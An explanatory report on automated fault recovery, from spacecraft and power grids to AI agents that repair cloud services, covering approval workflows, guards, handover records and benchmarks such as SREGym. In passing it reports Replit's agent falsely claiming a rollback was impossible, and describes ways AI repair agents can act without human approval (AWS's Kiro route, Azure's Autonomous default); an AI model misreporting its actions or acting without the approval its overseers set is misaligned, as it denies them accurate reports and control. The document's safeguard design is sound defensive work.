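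Autonomous recovery in orbit is still conservative, according to the survey *Space AI* (2025). The spacecraft typically isolates the suspect part, moves to a known safe configuration and waits for people to check.

### Restoring power after a fault

Power companies can't put a city into safe mode, so their automation tries to keep as many customers connected as possible. Suppose a tree falls on the middle section of a three-section feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to customers. A breaker opens and cuts power to all three sections. The automation locates the fault and opens the switches on both sides of it. It then reconnects the first section to its own substation and closes a switch that links the third section to a neighbouring feeder. Only customers on the middle section wait for a repair crew.

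The plan must pass several checks before any switch moves. Oracle's *Fault Location, Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)* describes software that first confirms that the breaker has locked open. The software then uses fault indicators along the line to find the damaged section, and calculates how power would flow after the switching.

That calculation uses the load from before the fault, because a section without power now draws nothing. If the neighbouring feeder can carry 10 megawatts and already carries 6, it can take on a section that used 3, but one that used 5 would overload it and could cut off customers who had never lost power.

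The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) reports on 266 such operations at utilities. Fully automatic switching typically took less than a minute, while switching that an operator had to approve could take five minutes or more. Compared with estimates for the same outages without the technology, automatic switching reduced the number of customers who lost power by 55%, and operator-approved switching by 35%.

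Much of this gap arises because the industry counts only interruptions of five minutes or longer. An approval that takes six minutes instead of four can therefore add thousands of customers to the count. Total minutes without power fell by 53% with automatic switching and 47% with approval, a much smaller difference. The results also come from different outages, partly at different utilities, so the effect of approval alone is uncertain.

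### Language models as grid operators

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested whether language models could do this switching. Five models with 3 to 24 billion parameters worked through 78,750 simulated episodes. In each episode, the damaged section had already been isolated, and the model could request reports, inspect locations and propose switch operations. The reports were often incomplete or wrong.

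A guard outside the model checked every proposal to connect a section to another feeder and rejected any that would create a loop or send power into the fault. It then calculated the result on a trial copy of the network and rejected any plan that would load equipment above 100.5% of its rating or move voltage more than 10% from normal.

The guard rejected 15,706 actions, and a replay showed that 96.4% of them would have caused a physical violation. The most common violation was an overload, as in the example of the neighbouring feeder. The models made roughly one unsafe proposal every five or six episodes, but none took effect, which Subrahmanyam and Choudhary credit to the guard rather than the models. However, the guard had access to the true state of the simulated network, which no real guard would have. On a real grid, a wrong reading could cause both the guard and the model to err.

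Subrahmanyam and Choudhary scored each episode from 0 (as good as the best plan they found) to 1 (no better than doing nothing). Every model's median score was 0, but in the worst 5% of episodes, even the best model scored at least 0.81. When reports were noisy, an idealised version of conventional restoration software averaged 0.054, better than the best language model's 0.089. Much larger models might close that gap, but conventional software already handles this task well.

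In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), the models draft plans of several steps, using only actions the simulator supplies. Conventional software tries each plan on a copy of the simulated grid. The system executes only the first step of the best plan, then measures the grid and plans again. A wrong forecast of a later step therefore does no harm if the system replans before reaching it, but the first step may still be irreversible.

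### Recovery in a chemical plant

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model one level above a plant's ordinary controllers. After a fault, the model chooses a new operating mode or new targets for temperature, level and flow, while the controllers continue to run the valves and pumps. A digital twin simulates each proposal, and fixed rules check the result. If the model can't produce an acceptable plan in time, a safety system takes over.

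They tested this only in simulation, on a plant that mixes liquids and on a chemical reactor. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs on the mixing plant and 28 of 30 on the reactor. The older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51 of 60 and 23 of 30. It failed in half of its runs with a worn main pump, typically because it switched that pump on along with the right equipment. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, it succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs. In most of the other six, it ran out of retries and the fallback took over, which the study counts as a failure even if the plant kept running.

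A successful recovery didn't always restore full service. In one run, deposits reduced the reactor's ability to shed heat, and its temperature rose past the safety threshold even at maximum cooling. The model's plan then cut the flow of ingredients, which stabilized the reactor but reduced its output.

Reactor runs with GPT-4.1-mini took 52 seconds on average. A reactor heating at 2 °C per second would warm by 104 °C in that time, so the model can handle only slow changes and the fallback has to handle fast ones. A more basic limit is that the twin can simulate only faults engineers have already modelled, so the plant would have to rely on its fixed limits and fallback for a new fault.

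In the companion guide *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) advise against using a language model where existing rules cover the faults or where the plant must react within milliseconds.

### Repairing satellites from the ground

*SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model on Earth. Its agents read the satellites' source code and telemetry, then write a software patch or choose a restart or a configuration reset. Each patch must pass tests on the ground before it is sent to a satellite. A separate update program on each satellite installs the patch and checks that the repaired application works.

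The experiment ran real flight-software components on a computer that simulated groups of 16 to 64 satellites and their limited radio contact. SatMend restored 192 of 224 faulty applications within ten minutes. A conventional table of responses restored 36, and the best of four other methods based on language models restored 124.

The comparison with the table is less impressive than it looks, because 140 of the 224 applications had faults in their code, which no restart or reset can fix. The applications were also copies of a handful of faulty programs, so much of the score reflects how quickly SatMend delivered each patch. In the hardest case, with 64 satellites, a broken communications gateway and 90 seconds of contact, SatMend restored only half the applications.

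The separate update program lets engineers send another repair if a patch breaks an application. In the experiment, this program always worked. On a real satellite, a fault that disabled it could leave engineers unable to send further repairs.

Small satellites in low orbit may be out of contact for about 85 minutes of every 96-minute orbit. *PHOENIX* (Islam and Moraliyage, 2026) proposes a small onboard model that would apply repairs during this time, when nobody could intervene. Commands from the ground would need approval from two additional AI agents, but the onboard model would act on its own conclusions without a similar check. Islam and Moraliyage simulated how often the satellite could reuse a stored repair and how much data it could avoid sending, but they haven't tested the repairs.

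*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) reports a test even further removed from actual flight. Three models chose from fixed options in ten written spacecraft emergencies, without being connected to a real or simulated vehicle.

### Continue or abort

A simulated underwater vehicle provides a clearer test of an irreversible choice. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026) moved the vehicle's centre of gravity forward, which pushed its nose down. Conventional software steered the vehicle and detected the problem, then prompted a language model to diagnose it and write a new mission. The model could either continue the mission or abort it by dropping a weight, which makes the vehicle float to the surface.

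A 5-millimetre shift was harmless because the vehicle's tail fin could correct it, so the right choice was to continue. A 5-centimetre shift was too large for the fin to correct, and the vehicle would keep sinking unless it dropped the weight. The table shows how often each model chose correctly, with 30 trials per figure.

| Model | Small shift, cruising | Small shift, descending | Large shift, cruising | Large shift, descending |
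|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 90% | 100% | 33% |
| gpt-oss | 53% | 27% | 93% | 80% |
| Nemotron | 3% | 7% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was by far the best at diagnosis, but it missed two-thirds of the necessary aborts during descent. A descending vehicle is supposed to point down and sink, which partly hides the fault. Gemma 4 responded correctly to every large shift only because it always aborted.

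This decision would suit a fixed monitor. The monitor could drop the weight whenever the fin had been at its limit for a set time and the vehicle was still sinking faster than commanded, regardless of the model's output. The model could then handle the milder faults, where a wrong answer does less harm.

### What carries over to software

The switching calculation works for software when a quantity approaches a limit at a known maximum rate. Suppose the shop's payment database has a 500-gigabyte disk that fills by at most 2 gigabytes a minute, and a fallback that blocks non-essential writes takes 3 minutes to take effect. The fallback must start by the time 494 gigabytes are used, because the disk could fill by another 6 gigabytes before the block takes effect.

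Many software failures have no such rate. Retries can multiply the load on a service within seconds, and a command to delete a database takes effect almost at once. Once a deletion has begun, a monitor can't switch in time, so the broker has to block the command before it runs.

The fallback also needs a known safe state. The shop's product catalogue has one, since it can become read-only and customers can still browse, but its payment service doesn't, because stopping payments is the outage the shop is trying to end. If a service that routes emergency calls stopped, people could die. Few online services could wait two hours for instructions, though a spacecraft can wait two weeks because it loses little except the work it would have done.

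An aircraft can't stop in mid-air either, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circling path as its fallback. The shop could queue orders during an outage and collect the payments later. Some of those payments would fail, and the shop would lose money on any goods it had already shipped. It could cap the loss by limiting the size of each order. The order queue must not depend on the payment database, or the same fault would disable both. Engineers should also switch to the queue regularly under real load, because otherwise the fallback would be untested too.

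The shop also needs a rule for leaving the fallback. If the agent regained control as soon as payments looked healthy, it could repeat the action that caused the trouble. Under NASA's practice, a spacecraft doesn't resume an interrupted sequence by itself unless a critical event requires it. The shop could likewise suspend the agent's write access when the fallback starts and let only an engineer restore it.

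## Bringing in people: approval and takeover

People have three roles in an automated repair, and they need different information in each. For example, the engineer who decides whether to restore the agent's write access needs to know what the agent did with it.

| Role | What the person needs to know | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | What it will change, the evidence for and against it, and what happens if it fails | A few minutes, while the outage continues |
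| Watching it run | The current step, its expected and measured effects, and where it is safe to stop | Seconds |
| Taking over after a failure | The original fault, everything the agent changed, and the present state | As long as the repair takes |

A person watching the repair can only help if the plan leaves time to react. Someone who needs 20 seconds to notice a problem and press a button can't stop a five-second command, only the one after it. The broker should therefore pause between important steps. Stopping halfway through a step can also leave the system worse off, so "stop" should normally mean completing or undoing the current step and starting no others.

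The stop control must also work on many agents at once. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes Google's "Red Button", which lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or require all agents to get approval before acting.

### An approval request for plan B

Suppose the shop's agent has reverted the configuration, seen no improvement and restored it. The agent then finds that one database transaction has locked the payments table, so every new payment waits behind it. Restarting the database would clear the lock, but the shop's policy requires an engineer's approval. The request could look like this:

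| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Restart the payment database, once |
| Problem | Payments have timed out since 14:02 |
| Already tried | Reverted the configuration at 14:07, no improvement, restored it at 14:09 |
| Evidence for | A transaction opened at 14:01 holds the lock, and 40 payments are waiting (link to the query) |
| Evidence against | The program that opened the transaction is still running and may lock the table again |
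| Alternative | End only that transaction, which an engineer can do but the agent can't |
| Expected effect | Payments and refunds stop for about 90 seconds |
| No way back | The 40 payments in progress are lost |
| If it fails | Switch to the standby copy (healthy at 14:11); the outage could last 150 minutes |
| If you reject it | Payments stay down until an engineer fixes them, in perhaps 40 minutes |
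| Expires | 14:20, or earlier if the standby copy becomes unhealthy |

The line that gives the alternative may be the most useful. Ending one transaction is much less disruptive than restarting the database, but it isn't on the agent's list of permitted actions. An engineer who saw only "approve" and "deny" could easily overlook that option.

The request leaves out the agent's own estimate of success because models' estimates tend to be far too high. The engineer can instead judge whether the restart is at least 76% likely to work, the threshold calculated earlier for these outage times.

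Real requests can be much shorter. The sample in Microsoft's *Run Modes* identifies a slow application, attributes the problem to high memory use, proposes a restart and lists 30 to 60 seconds of expected downtime. It doesn't mention earlier attempts or how to undo the restart. Conference slides by Papapanagiotou (2025) call for a dry-run preview, a reason and a link to the incident ticket before a person confirms any change.

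Approval also needs a clear scope. AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a reference page for programmers, gives "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as example button labels. For a database restart, the shop should offer "Approve Exact" but not "Approve Broader", which might permit a second restart that nobody had considered. The broker must check the standby copy again after the engineer approves, since several minutes may have passed.

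### How AWS and Microsoft divide authority

AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent both investigate cloud incidents and can carry out repairs. Their documentation from late 2026 divides authority as follows:

| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs automatically | The investigation, up to a proposed plan | Read commands, and changes in Autonomous mode |
| Needs approval | Every change | Changes to Azure infrastructure in Review mode |
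| Who approves | An operator | An SRE Agent Administrator |
| How to configure it | Register a role for each account and switch on agent actions | Choose a mode for each response plan and scheduled task |

Until 25 August 2026, AWS's agent could only read, not make changes. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested its new ability to make them. AWS's ready-made role permits almost everything except managing identities and credentials, but it only sets the upper limit on the agent's permissions. When an operator approves a change, the agent receives temporary credentials for that operation alone, and only if the operation is on a list AWS maintains. The agent will not delete resources, even if the role permits it and an operator approves.

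Takayama broke a demonstration system in two ways. In one case, the agent planned to restore a missing firewall rule but couldn't, because the role permitted this but AWS's list did not. In the other, the agent proposed restoring a missing network route, Takayama pressed "Approve", and the application recovered.

AWS also explains on its developer blog how to bypass these prompts by passing each finished plan automatically to the Kiro coding tool. Kiro then runs without asking for approval and may write files and execute shell commands. A team that uses this method has to put the human decision elsewhere, such as in a review of the code Kiro produces.

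In Azure, an agent in Review mode proposes a change and waits for approval, while one in Autonomous mode acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, and new agents start in it. But incident response plans and scheduled tasks have their own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. A team could therefore set up an agent in Review mode, add a response plan without changing its default, and get repairs that nobody approved.

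Review mode also covers only infrastructure commands, so the agent can still send e-mails or post messages without approval unless the team sets separate rules for those tools. According to Microsoft, an agent with only read permission can request the use of an administrator's permissions for one action, after which it returns to its own identity. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing Azure SRE Agent in Azure Managed Grafana* announced a preview that puts the approval request beside the dashboard the engineer is reading. This makes it easier to check the agent's evidence before approving the action.

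### A decision queue at Kiro

The AWS team that runs Kiro's own service gives its agent less authority than either product allows. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's responses were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, linking each claim to the query behind it. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity. The engineer read the evidence and chose the next step in a one-sentence reply.

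Because 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, restricting the rest barely limits the investigation. Only people may close a ticket or change its severity, according to Somarouthu's August 2026 account. The agent has also begun to draft repairs, but an engineer must review each one. Somarouthu says the engineer's pager is turning into a "decision queue".

### The attention budget

A decision queue can still grow too long. Suppose an agent writes 200 plans a week, the broker sends 35% of them to people (GuardedAct's share), and each review takes 10 minutes. The 70 reviews would take about 12 hours a week. If a stricter threshold sent 80% to people, reviews would take almost 27 hours.

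Requests won't arrive evenly, so even if twelve hours of review a week may be manageable for a team, a large outage can cause delays. If ten requests come in during the first hour, one engineer needs 100 minutes to review them, and payments or other services may stay down in the meantime. Cutting each review to two minutes would bring the weekly total down to 2 hours and 20 minutes, but two minutes is barely enough to read the request for plan B and leaves no time to open the query behind it.

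*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the same trade-off at Microsoft. Human review makes an agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials do the opposite. Microsoft responded by moving control into the software around the model. AWS is trying something similar with Greenlight, which has been in preview since December 2026 and uses mathematical proof to show that an agent will stay within rules the customer has defined. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) presents it as a response to agents that constantly wait for people.

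A proof like this can replace an approval that only checks a rule, such as "never restart two databases at once". It can't replace the approval for plan B, where the rules permit the restart and the engineer has to judge whether it is worth losing 40 payments. The shop should save its engineers' time for such decisions and let easily reversible repairs run without approval.

### When nearly every request is sound

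If 2% of the 70 weekly requests are bad, an average of 1.4 a week, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time. After months of mostly sound requests, careful reading starts to seem like wasted effort. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without looking for evidence against it.

Palcuie, the Anthropic reliability engineer, describes Claude repeatedly misdiagnosing a lost cache. Anthropic's servers cache partly processed prompts, and when they lose the cache they have to process many prompts again, so requests and errors rise together. Claude blamed the errors on the rise in requests and recommended more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times, and expects that a new team member would immediately believe Claude's diagnosis. The Amazon engineer who followed advice drawn from an outdated wiki actually made this kind of mistake.

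Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that reviewers who must read every line of four to ten times as much code will tire and start rubber-stamping it. They want engineers to review designs and policies instead. In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko (2026) tells other reliability engineers that keeping a human in the loop "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions. These are experienced people's judgements, and none of them includes a measured rate of rubber-stamping for repair plans.

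The shop could measure its own reviewers' miss rate by occasionally adding a fake request with a known flaw, such as a restart of the wrong database, which the broker would never execute. If reviewers approved 12 of 40 fakes, their miss rate would be about 30%. At 1.4 bad requests a week, they would approve about 22 a year. Reviewers should know that the tests exist, and the tests should stop during a serious outage, when they would waste time.

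It may also help to show the engineer the raw measurements before the agent's diagnosis, so the engineer can form an opinion first.

### Who should respond first

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should be the first responders and page a person only when they meet something genuinely new. Teams used to set their alarms to ignore weak signals because engineers' attention was scarce. An agent can examine thousands of these signals and close the false alarms. For real faults, it writes a fix, and an engineer often only has to accept or reject a pull request (a proposed code change). Tane is building a product on this idea, and NeuBird already sells something similar. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that in December 2026 NeuBird launched an agent that acts as incident commander, the role that coordinates a response.

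Tane's argument is convincing for investigation. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the team that runs the company's system for testing and merging code has used Claude as first responder for months. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and most of its fixes are pull requests that the on-call engineer reviews. When a colleague reported one evening that about 44 tests weren't running, Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a setting that morning, and judged that the change was safe to reverse. The on-call engineer asked the colleague to reverse it, and Claude confirmed the recovery three minutes later.

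The paging rule is the weak point because it works only if the agent can detect when it is stuck. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, a model could barely tell its failures from its successes. An agent that is confidently wrong will keep trying instead of paging anyone.

This case worries Hochstein, who replied to Tane with a warning about engineers who arrive after failed repairs. Hochstein starts from Ashby's law, the principle that a controller must be complex to handle many different situations. That complexity also makes the controller's behaviour harder for people to understand when it fails. Hochstein expects more capable models to make this worse, because models can become more capable without becoming more like people.

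The safeguards on execution address much of this. If the broker undoes each failed attempt, limits the number of attempts and keeps a log, the engineer should find something close to the original fault. But the broker can't undo every action and may not notice hidden damage, so the agent should page an engineer before it tries anything that is hard to undo, rather than after it fails. Palcuie estimates that an engineer takes 5 to 10 minutes to reach a computer. STRATUS needed about 13.5 minutes per problem when it could undo and retry, so an engineer paged at the start would usually be ready before it finished.

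### Losing the practice that takeover needs

Even a well-informed engineer may be out of practice. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, applies the human-factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation takes over the routine work through which operators learn but leaves them responsible for the rare and difficult cases, so they need more training than before. Kalache predicts that agents will shorten most incidents but that complex ones will take much longer.

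Kalache's example is TransAsia Airways Flight 235. Shortly after take-off, the propeller on the right engine automatically went into the position for a failed engine. The aircraft could have flown on the left engine, but the crew misidentified the problem, and the plane crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Airlines train for such failures in simulators, and under American rules captains must have training or a proficiency check every six months. Kalache wants software engineers to train regularly in the same way. Rootly, Kalache's employer, offers simulated incidents with a partner, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

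Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google disagree, calling it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that don't scale. They think engineers should design the limits on agents and judge their performance. That is a reasonable use of most engineers' time, but Google's repair agent hands an incident to a person when it can't find the cause or reaches the edge of its safe limits, so somebody still needs to know how to repair the system by hand.

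Bainbridge also recommended regular hands-on control, which causes little delay in software. The shop could let an engineer handle one in ten routine incidents while the agent only watches. If there are 50 routine incidents a month and the engineer takes 20 minutes longer on each one, this adds 100 minutes of recovery time a month. The shop should pick incidents that don't stop customers from paying. Simulations can cover failures that are too rare or dangerous to practise on the live system.

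Palcuie takes a position between these views. In a March 2026 talk, Palcuie said that Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents and pointed out that the reliability team was still hiring. But Palcuie finds Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, Claude investigated what looked like an ordinary software error and found about 200 accounts each sending exactly 22 images, part of a group of roughly 4,000 suspicious accounts. Without Claude, Palcuie would have reported a bug and missed the fraud.

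Palcuie starts the agent when the page goes out so that the evidence is ready when the engineer sits down, and hopes that models will eventually handle obvious rollbacks. It is still unclear what an engineer learns by approving a rollback that Claude suggested. Palcuie adds that engineers who get woken up have a strong reason to fix the underlying fault and may lose that reason if an agent quietly restarts the service every night, a problem that simulators don't solve.

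Palcuie's team and the other Anthropic team differ partly because they run different systems. A wrong repair to the testing system delays Anthropic's engineers, while one to Claude's servers affects customers. Newer models may also be better at finding causes than those Palcuie was using in March. For now, having the agent investigate first and an engineer decide on risky repairs keeps most of the speed Tane wants.

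### What a handover record contains

An engineer taking over has to separate the original fault from the effects of the repairs. Suppose the shop's engineer approved the restart at 14:16 and payments failed again a few minutes later. The record for the next engineer needs four parts:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original fault | Payments timed out from 14:02. Refunds worked. A transaction had locked the payments table. |
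| Actions taken | 14:07 configuration changed from version 42 to 41. 14:09 changed back. 14:16 database restarted with an engineer's approval. |
| Present state at 14:21 | Database running, refunds working, payments timing out. A sales-report program has locked the table again. 40 payments ended partway, and some customers may have paid without getting an order. |
| What can still be undone | The configuration is already restored. A switch to the standby copy is possible. The interrupted payments need checking by hand. |

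The original fault must be recorded before the first change. Without that record, the engineer couldn't tell that the restart caused the 40 incomplete payments. The failed restart also provides new evidence. The lock returned as soon as the sales-report program reconnected, so the engineer should stop that program before trying anything else.

The broker should write the facts in this record from its own log, because an agent's account of its actions can be wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible when it wasn't. The agent can add its current and rejected theories, labeled as theories and linked to the evidence. Palcuie uses a similar rule for post-incident reports. Claude marks anything uncertain for a person to check, and nobody treats the report as official until someone has resolved every mark.

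Google's agent posts its entire investigation history when it escalates, so the engineer doesn't have to start again, but the history is too long to read during an outage. At shift changes, Palcuie has Claude summarize 200 to 400 messages in a paragraph with links. The four-part record can serve as that paragraph, with a link to the full history.

When the engineer accepts the handover, the broker should cancel any pending steps, revoke the agent's write credential and transfer the lock on the payment service to the engineer. The agent can still read telemetry and answer questions, but it cannot change the system while the engineer is trying to understand it.

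## Testing the whole system and widening its authority

The shop's safeguards may each work separately and still fail together, as AWS's reasonable DNS rules did. Before the agent gets write access to the live shop, engineers should break a test copy and let the whole system try to repair it.

### Breaking a test system on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault into a running system to see how the system, or whoever looks after it, responds. To test a repair agent, engineers deploy an application on a test cluster and send it simulated user traffic. One program then introduces a fault, the agent investigates and attempts a repair, and another program checks the result. The test system has to be live because a recorded incident can be used to test a diagnosis but won't change in response to a repair.

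The fault should be a real defect. Many fault-injection tools only create symptoms, for example by dropping packets or slowing a processor. The agent then has nothing to repair, and the failure ends only when the tool stops. Clark and colleagues point out that MicroRemed, another collection of test failures, takes all its faults from such a tool. To test the shop's agent on payment timeouts, engineers should put a wrong value in the payment service's configuration instead of delaying its network traffic.

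The test also needs noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as another program crashing and restarting. Live systems always have some, and an agent that has only seen tests without noise may mistake the first odd event it sees for the cause. Finally, some of the faults should be unlike any that the developers used while building the agent. Otherwise a high score may only show that they tuned the agent to the test.

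SREGym meets most of these requirements. Its 90 problems include wrong port numbers, missing settings, failing disks and faults in the software that manages the cluster. Of the 90, 34 come from the older collections AIOpsLab and ITBench, 43 resemble those, and 13 involve new types of failure. During the noisy tests, SREGym started two random disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes.

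### What SREGym found

Clark and colleagues ran each problem three times with four combinations of agent and model, with and without noise. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents, while STRATUS specialises in repairing cloud systems and can undo failed attempts. The table shows how often each one restored the system.

| Agent and model | All problems, no noise | All problems, noise | New failure types, noise |
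|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 30.8% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 23.1% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 28.2% |

STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 had the best score in clean conditions but lost more than half of it on new failures with noise, so a team that had tested only in clean conditions would have picked the wrong agent. It often ran out of its 30 minutes when there was noise, and after a wrong diagnosis it averaged 1.61 attempts instead of 3.82. Claude Code used the same model and its score hardly changed, so the software around the model can matter as much as the model itself.

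The last column is uncertain because it covers only 13 problems. On those problems, Claude Code both found the cause and fixed the failure in 28.2% of runs without noise and 48.7% with noise. Noise is unlikely to help an agent, so much of that difference is probably due to chance.

The agents tended to blame the first plausible abnormality they found. In one problem, a database had an invalid password, so a service that depended on it kept crashing. One agent repeatedly came across the command that set the password but still blamed a low memory limit. In another problem, a faulty disk returned read errors. Across all nine runs without noise, STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex never identified the disk as the cause, and none of the agents suggested testing it.

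### The retry storm

One of SREGym's metastable failures is a retry storm that starts with 3,000 requests a second to a hotel-booking application. With up to 30 retries per request, the application may have to handle 3,000 × 31 = 93,000 attempts a second.

Suppose the application can handle 4,000 attempts a second, which is enough until a brief strain on the processors sets off retries. When the strain ends, the application regains that capacity, but it now receives far more than 4,000 attempts a second.

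Correcting the retry setting may not end the storm. With only one retry per request, the application would still receive 6,000 attempts a second while every first attempt timed out. Someone also has to clear the backlog by restarting the application or briefly blocking traffic. First attempts then succeed, and the load returns to 3,000 attempts a second.

Each of SREGym's metastable problems combines a fault in the application with a limit on processor time or memory that leaves little spare capacity. The limit produces no error messages, so an agent can find it only by reading the deployment settings. No agent identified both causes in any run. Some agents still restored service by correcting the application's settings and restarting it. If they left the tight limit in place, the application would have little protection against the next surge.

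In another metastable problem, a bad setting made programs spend too much time clearing unused memory. An agent noticed a 300-millisecond gap between two services, concluded that a network rule was delaying traffic, and proposed fixing a rule that didn't exist.

### Successful repairs after a wrong diagnosis

Agents still restored service in 22% to 62% of the runs where their first diagnosis was wrong, depending on the agent, the model and the noise. Clark and colleagues' figures also imply that 16% to 36% of all successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis.

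Some of these successes came from matching a symptom to an action that works for many causes, such as a restart. In others, the agent saw that the failure persisted and revised its diagnosis. SREGym grades the diagnosis that the agent submits before starting the repair, so an agent that finds the real cause partway through the repair is still marked wrong.

A successful repair is weak evidence that the agent understood the fault. This hardly matters for mitigation, but the team shouldn't close the investigation or reuse the plan until somebody has confirmed the cause.

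### Results from newer systems

SREGym's published repair rates come from models that are now several releases old, so current models may well do better. Clark and colleagues note that SREGym results also exist for two commercial products released in October 2026, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0.

The SREGym team has since tested a very different approach to diagnosis. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, October 2026) describes a conventional program that collects evidence from the cluster and uses Jev, a fast model that can only choose from supplied options, to identify the faulty component. It passed 80 of 105 diagnoses on 21 faults, with a median time of 14.6 seconds and a total model cost of about 15 cents. The same team built the test and the evidence collector, so the collector may suit these faults better than faults chosen by others.

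Models score lower on other tests of diagnosis. In ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave models snapshots of incidents, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47% in May. Longer investigations didn't necessarily help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored about 46%. Traversal built *ORCA-Bench* with researchers at Cornell Tech and Columbia University. It has 1,079 incidents in a system of 19 services. The best models found the root cause 25% of the time and named an implausible one in up to 40% of incidents. Traversal has a commercial interest in showing that general models struggle with this work.

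The three scores aren't comparable because the faults, evidence and grading differ. They also measure only diagnosis, so they can't show whether an agent is safe to act on a live system.

### What a success rate leaves out

SREGym reports correct diagnoses, successful repairs, time and the amount of text the model processes. It records the same failure whether an agent changes nothing or deletes the database.

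Longer outages after failed repairs can outweigh a higher success rate, so ranking agents by success rate alone can put the worse one first. In the shop's earlier figures, a successful repair ends the outage in 5 minutes. If one agent succeeds 80% of the time and its failures lead to 50-minute outages, its average outage is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 minutes. If a second agent succeeds 90% of the time but its failures lead to 150-minute outages, its average is 19.5 minutes.

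A success rate also doesn't measure how bad the outage gets during the attempt, and it can leave out damage found later, such as payments recorded in the wrong currency.

Bilal and colleagues propose judging the whole workflow, including the quality of the evidence, compliance with policy, recovery, calibration and the amount of human intervention. A scorecard that concentrates on harm could look like this:

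| Measure | How to calculate it | Tests that report it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Share of incidents in which the fault is gone and the service is healthy | SREGym |
| Correct cause | Share of diagnoses that name the real fault | SREGym, ITBench-AA, ORCA-Bench |
| False remediation | Share of executed actions that fail or make the incident worse | Dai and colleagues, without a stated denominator |
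| Collateral damage | Share of healthy services that the repair degrades | The GuardedAct experiment |
| Harmful runs | Share of runs in which delays or errors get clearly worse | Bindschaedler, if the harm lasts over 30 seconds |
| Peak severity | Highest severity score between the first action and the end | STRATUS calculates severity, but its rule compares only the states before and after a plan |
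| Later damage | Relapses and data errors found within a week | SREGym watches for relapses, but only during the test |
| Work for people | Escalations, and minutes spent on reviews and cleaning up | Dai and colleagues and GuardedAct report escalations, but not the minutes |

The shop will therefore have to collect some of these measurements itself. Data errors are easier to find in a test than in production because the engineers know every simulated payment they sent. After the test, the database should contain exactly one record of each payment the service confirmed, with the right amount and currency. In the live shop, an engineer could compare the database with the bank's records the next day.

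Like the risks in Dai and colleagues' method, these measures should stay separate instead of becoming one overall number.

### Testing the safeguards with a bad agent

If a capable agent causes no harm in a test, either the safeguards worked or it never tried anything dangerous. To find out whether the safeguards work, the shop can replace the model with a short script that proposes bad plans on purpose. It could request plan C, ask to drain both copies of the payment service, or ask for a restart just after the standby database has failed. Habibi and Leon-Garcia did this on a small scale when they gave their validator 11 deliberately bad inputs.

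Engineers should also test how the safeguards handle failures. They can crash the broker halfway through a plan, feed it an out-of-date health report, make an undo step fail, or cut off the API server. Each test passes if the system stops in a known state and pages someone. These tests don't involve the model, so engineers can easily repeat them whenever they change the broker.

### How many harmless trials are enough

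Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a harmful action. If its true chance of causing harm in each trial is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Bindschaedler's restricted agent caused no harm in 30 runs, which is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 10%. This upper bound would fall to 1% after 300 trials without harm and to 0.1% after 3,000. If one trial caused harm, the bound would be about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the agent would need roughly 4,700 trials to show a rate below 0.1%.

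Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reported "zero critical incidents" from the company's network-repair system in June 2026. The evaluation doesn't include the number of attempted repairs, which is needed to calculate an upper bound on the rate of critical incidents. The true rate could be as high as 1% if there were 300 attempts, but no higher than about 0.01% if there were 30,000. The system had been in use for months on a network with millions of customers, so there may well have been many attempts.

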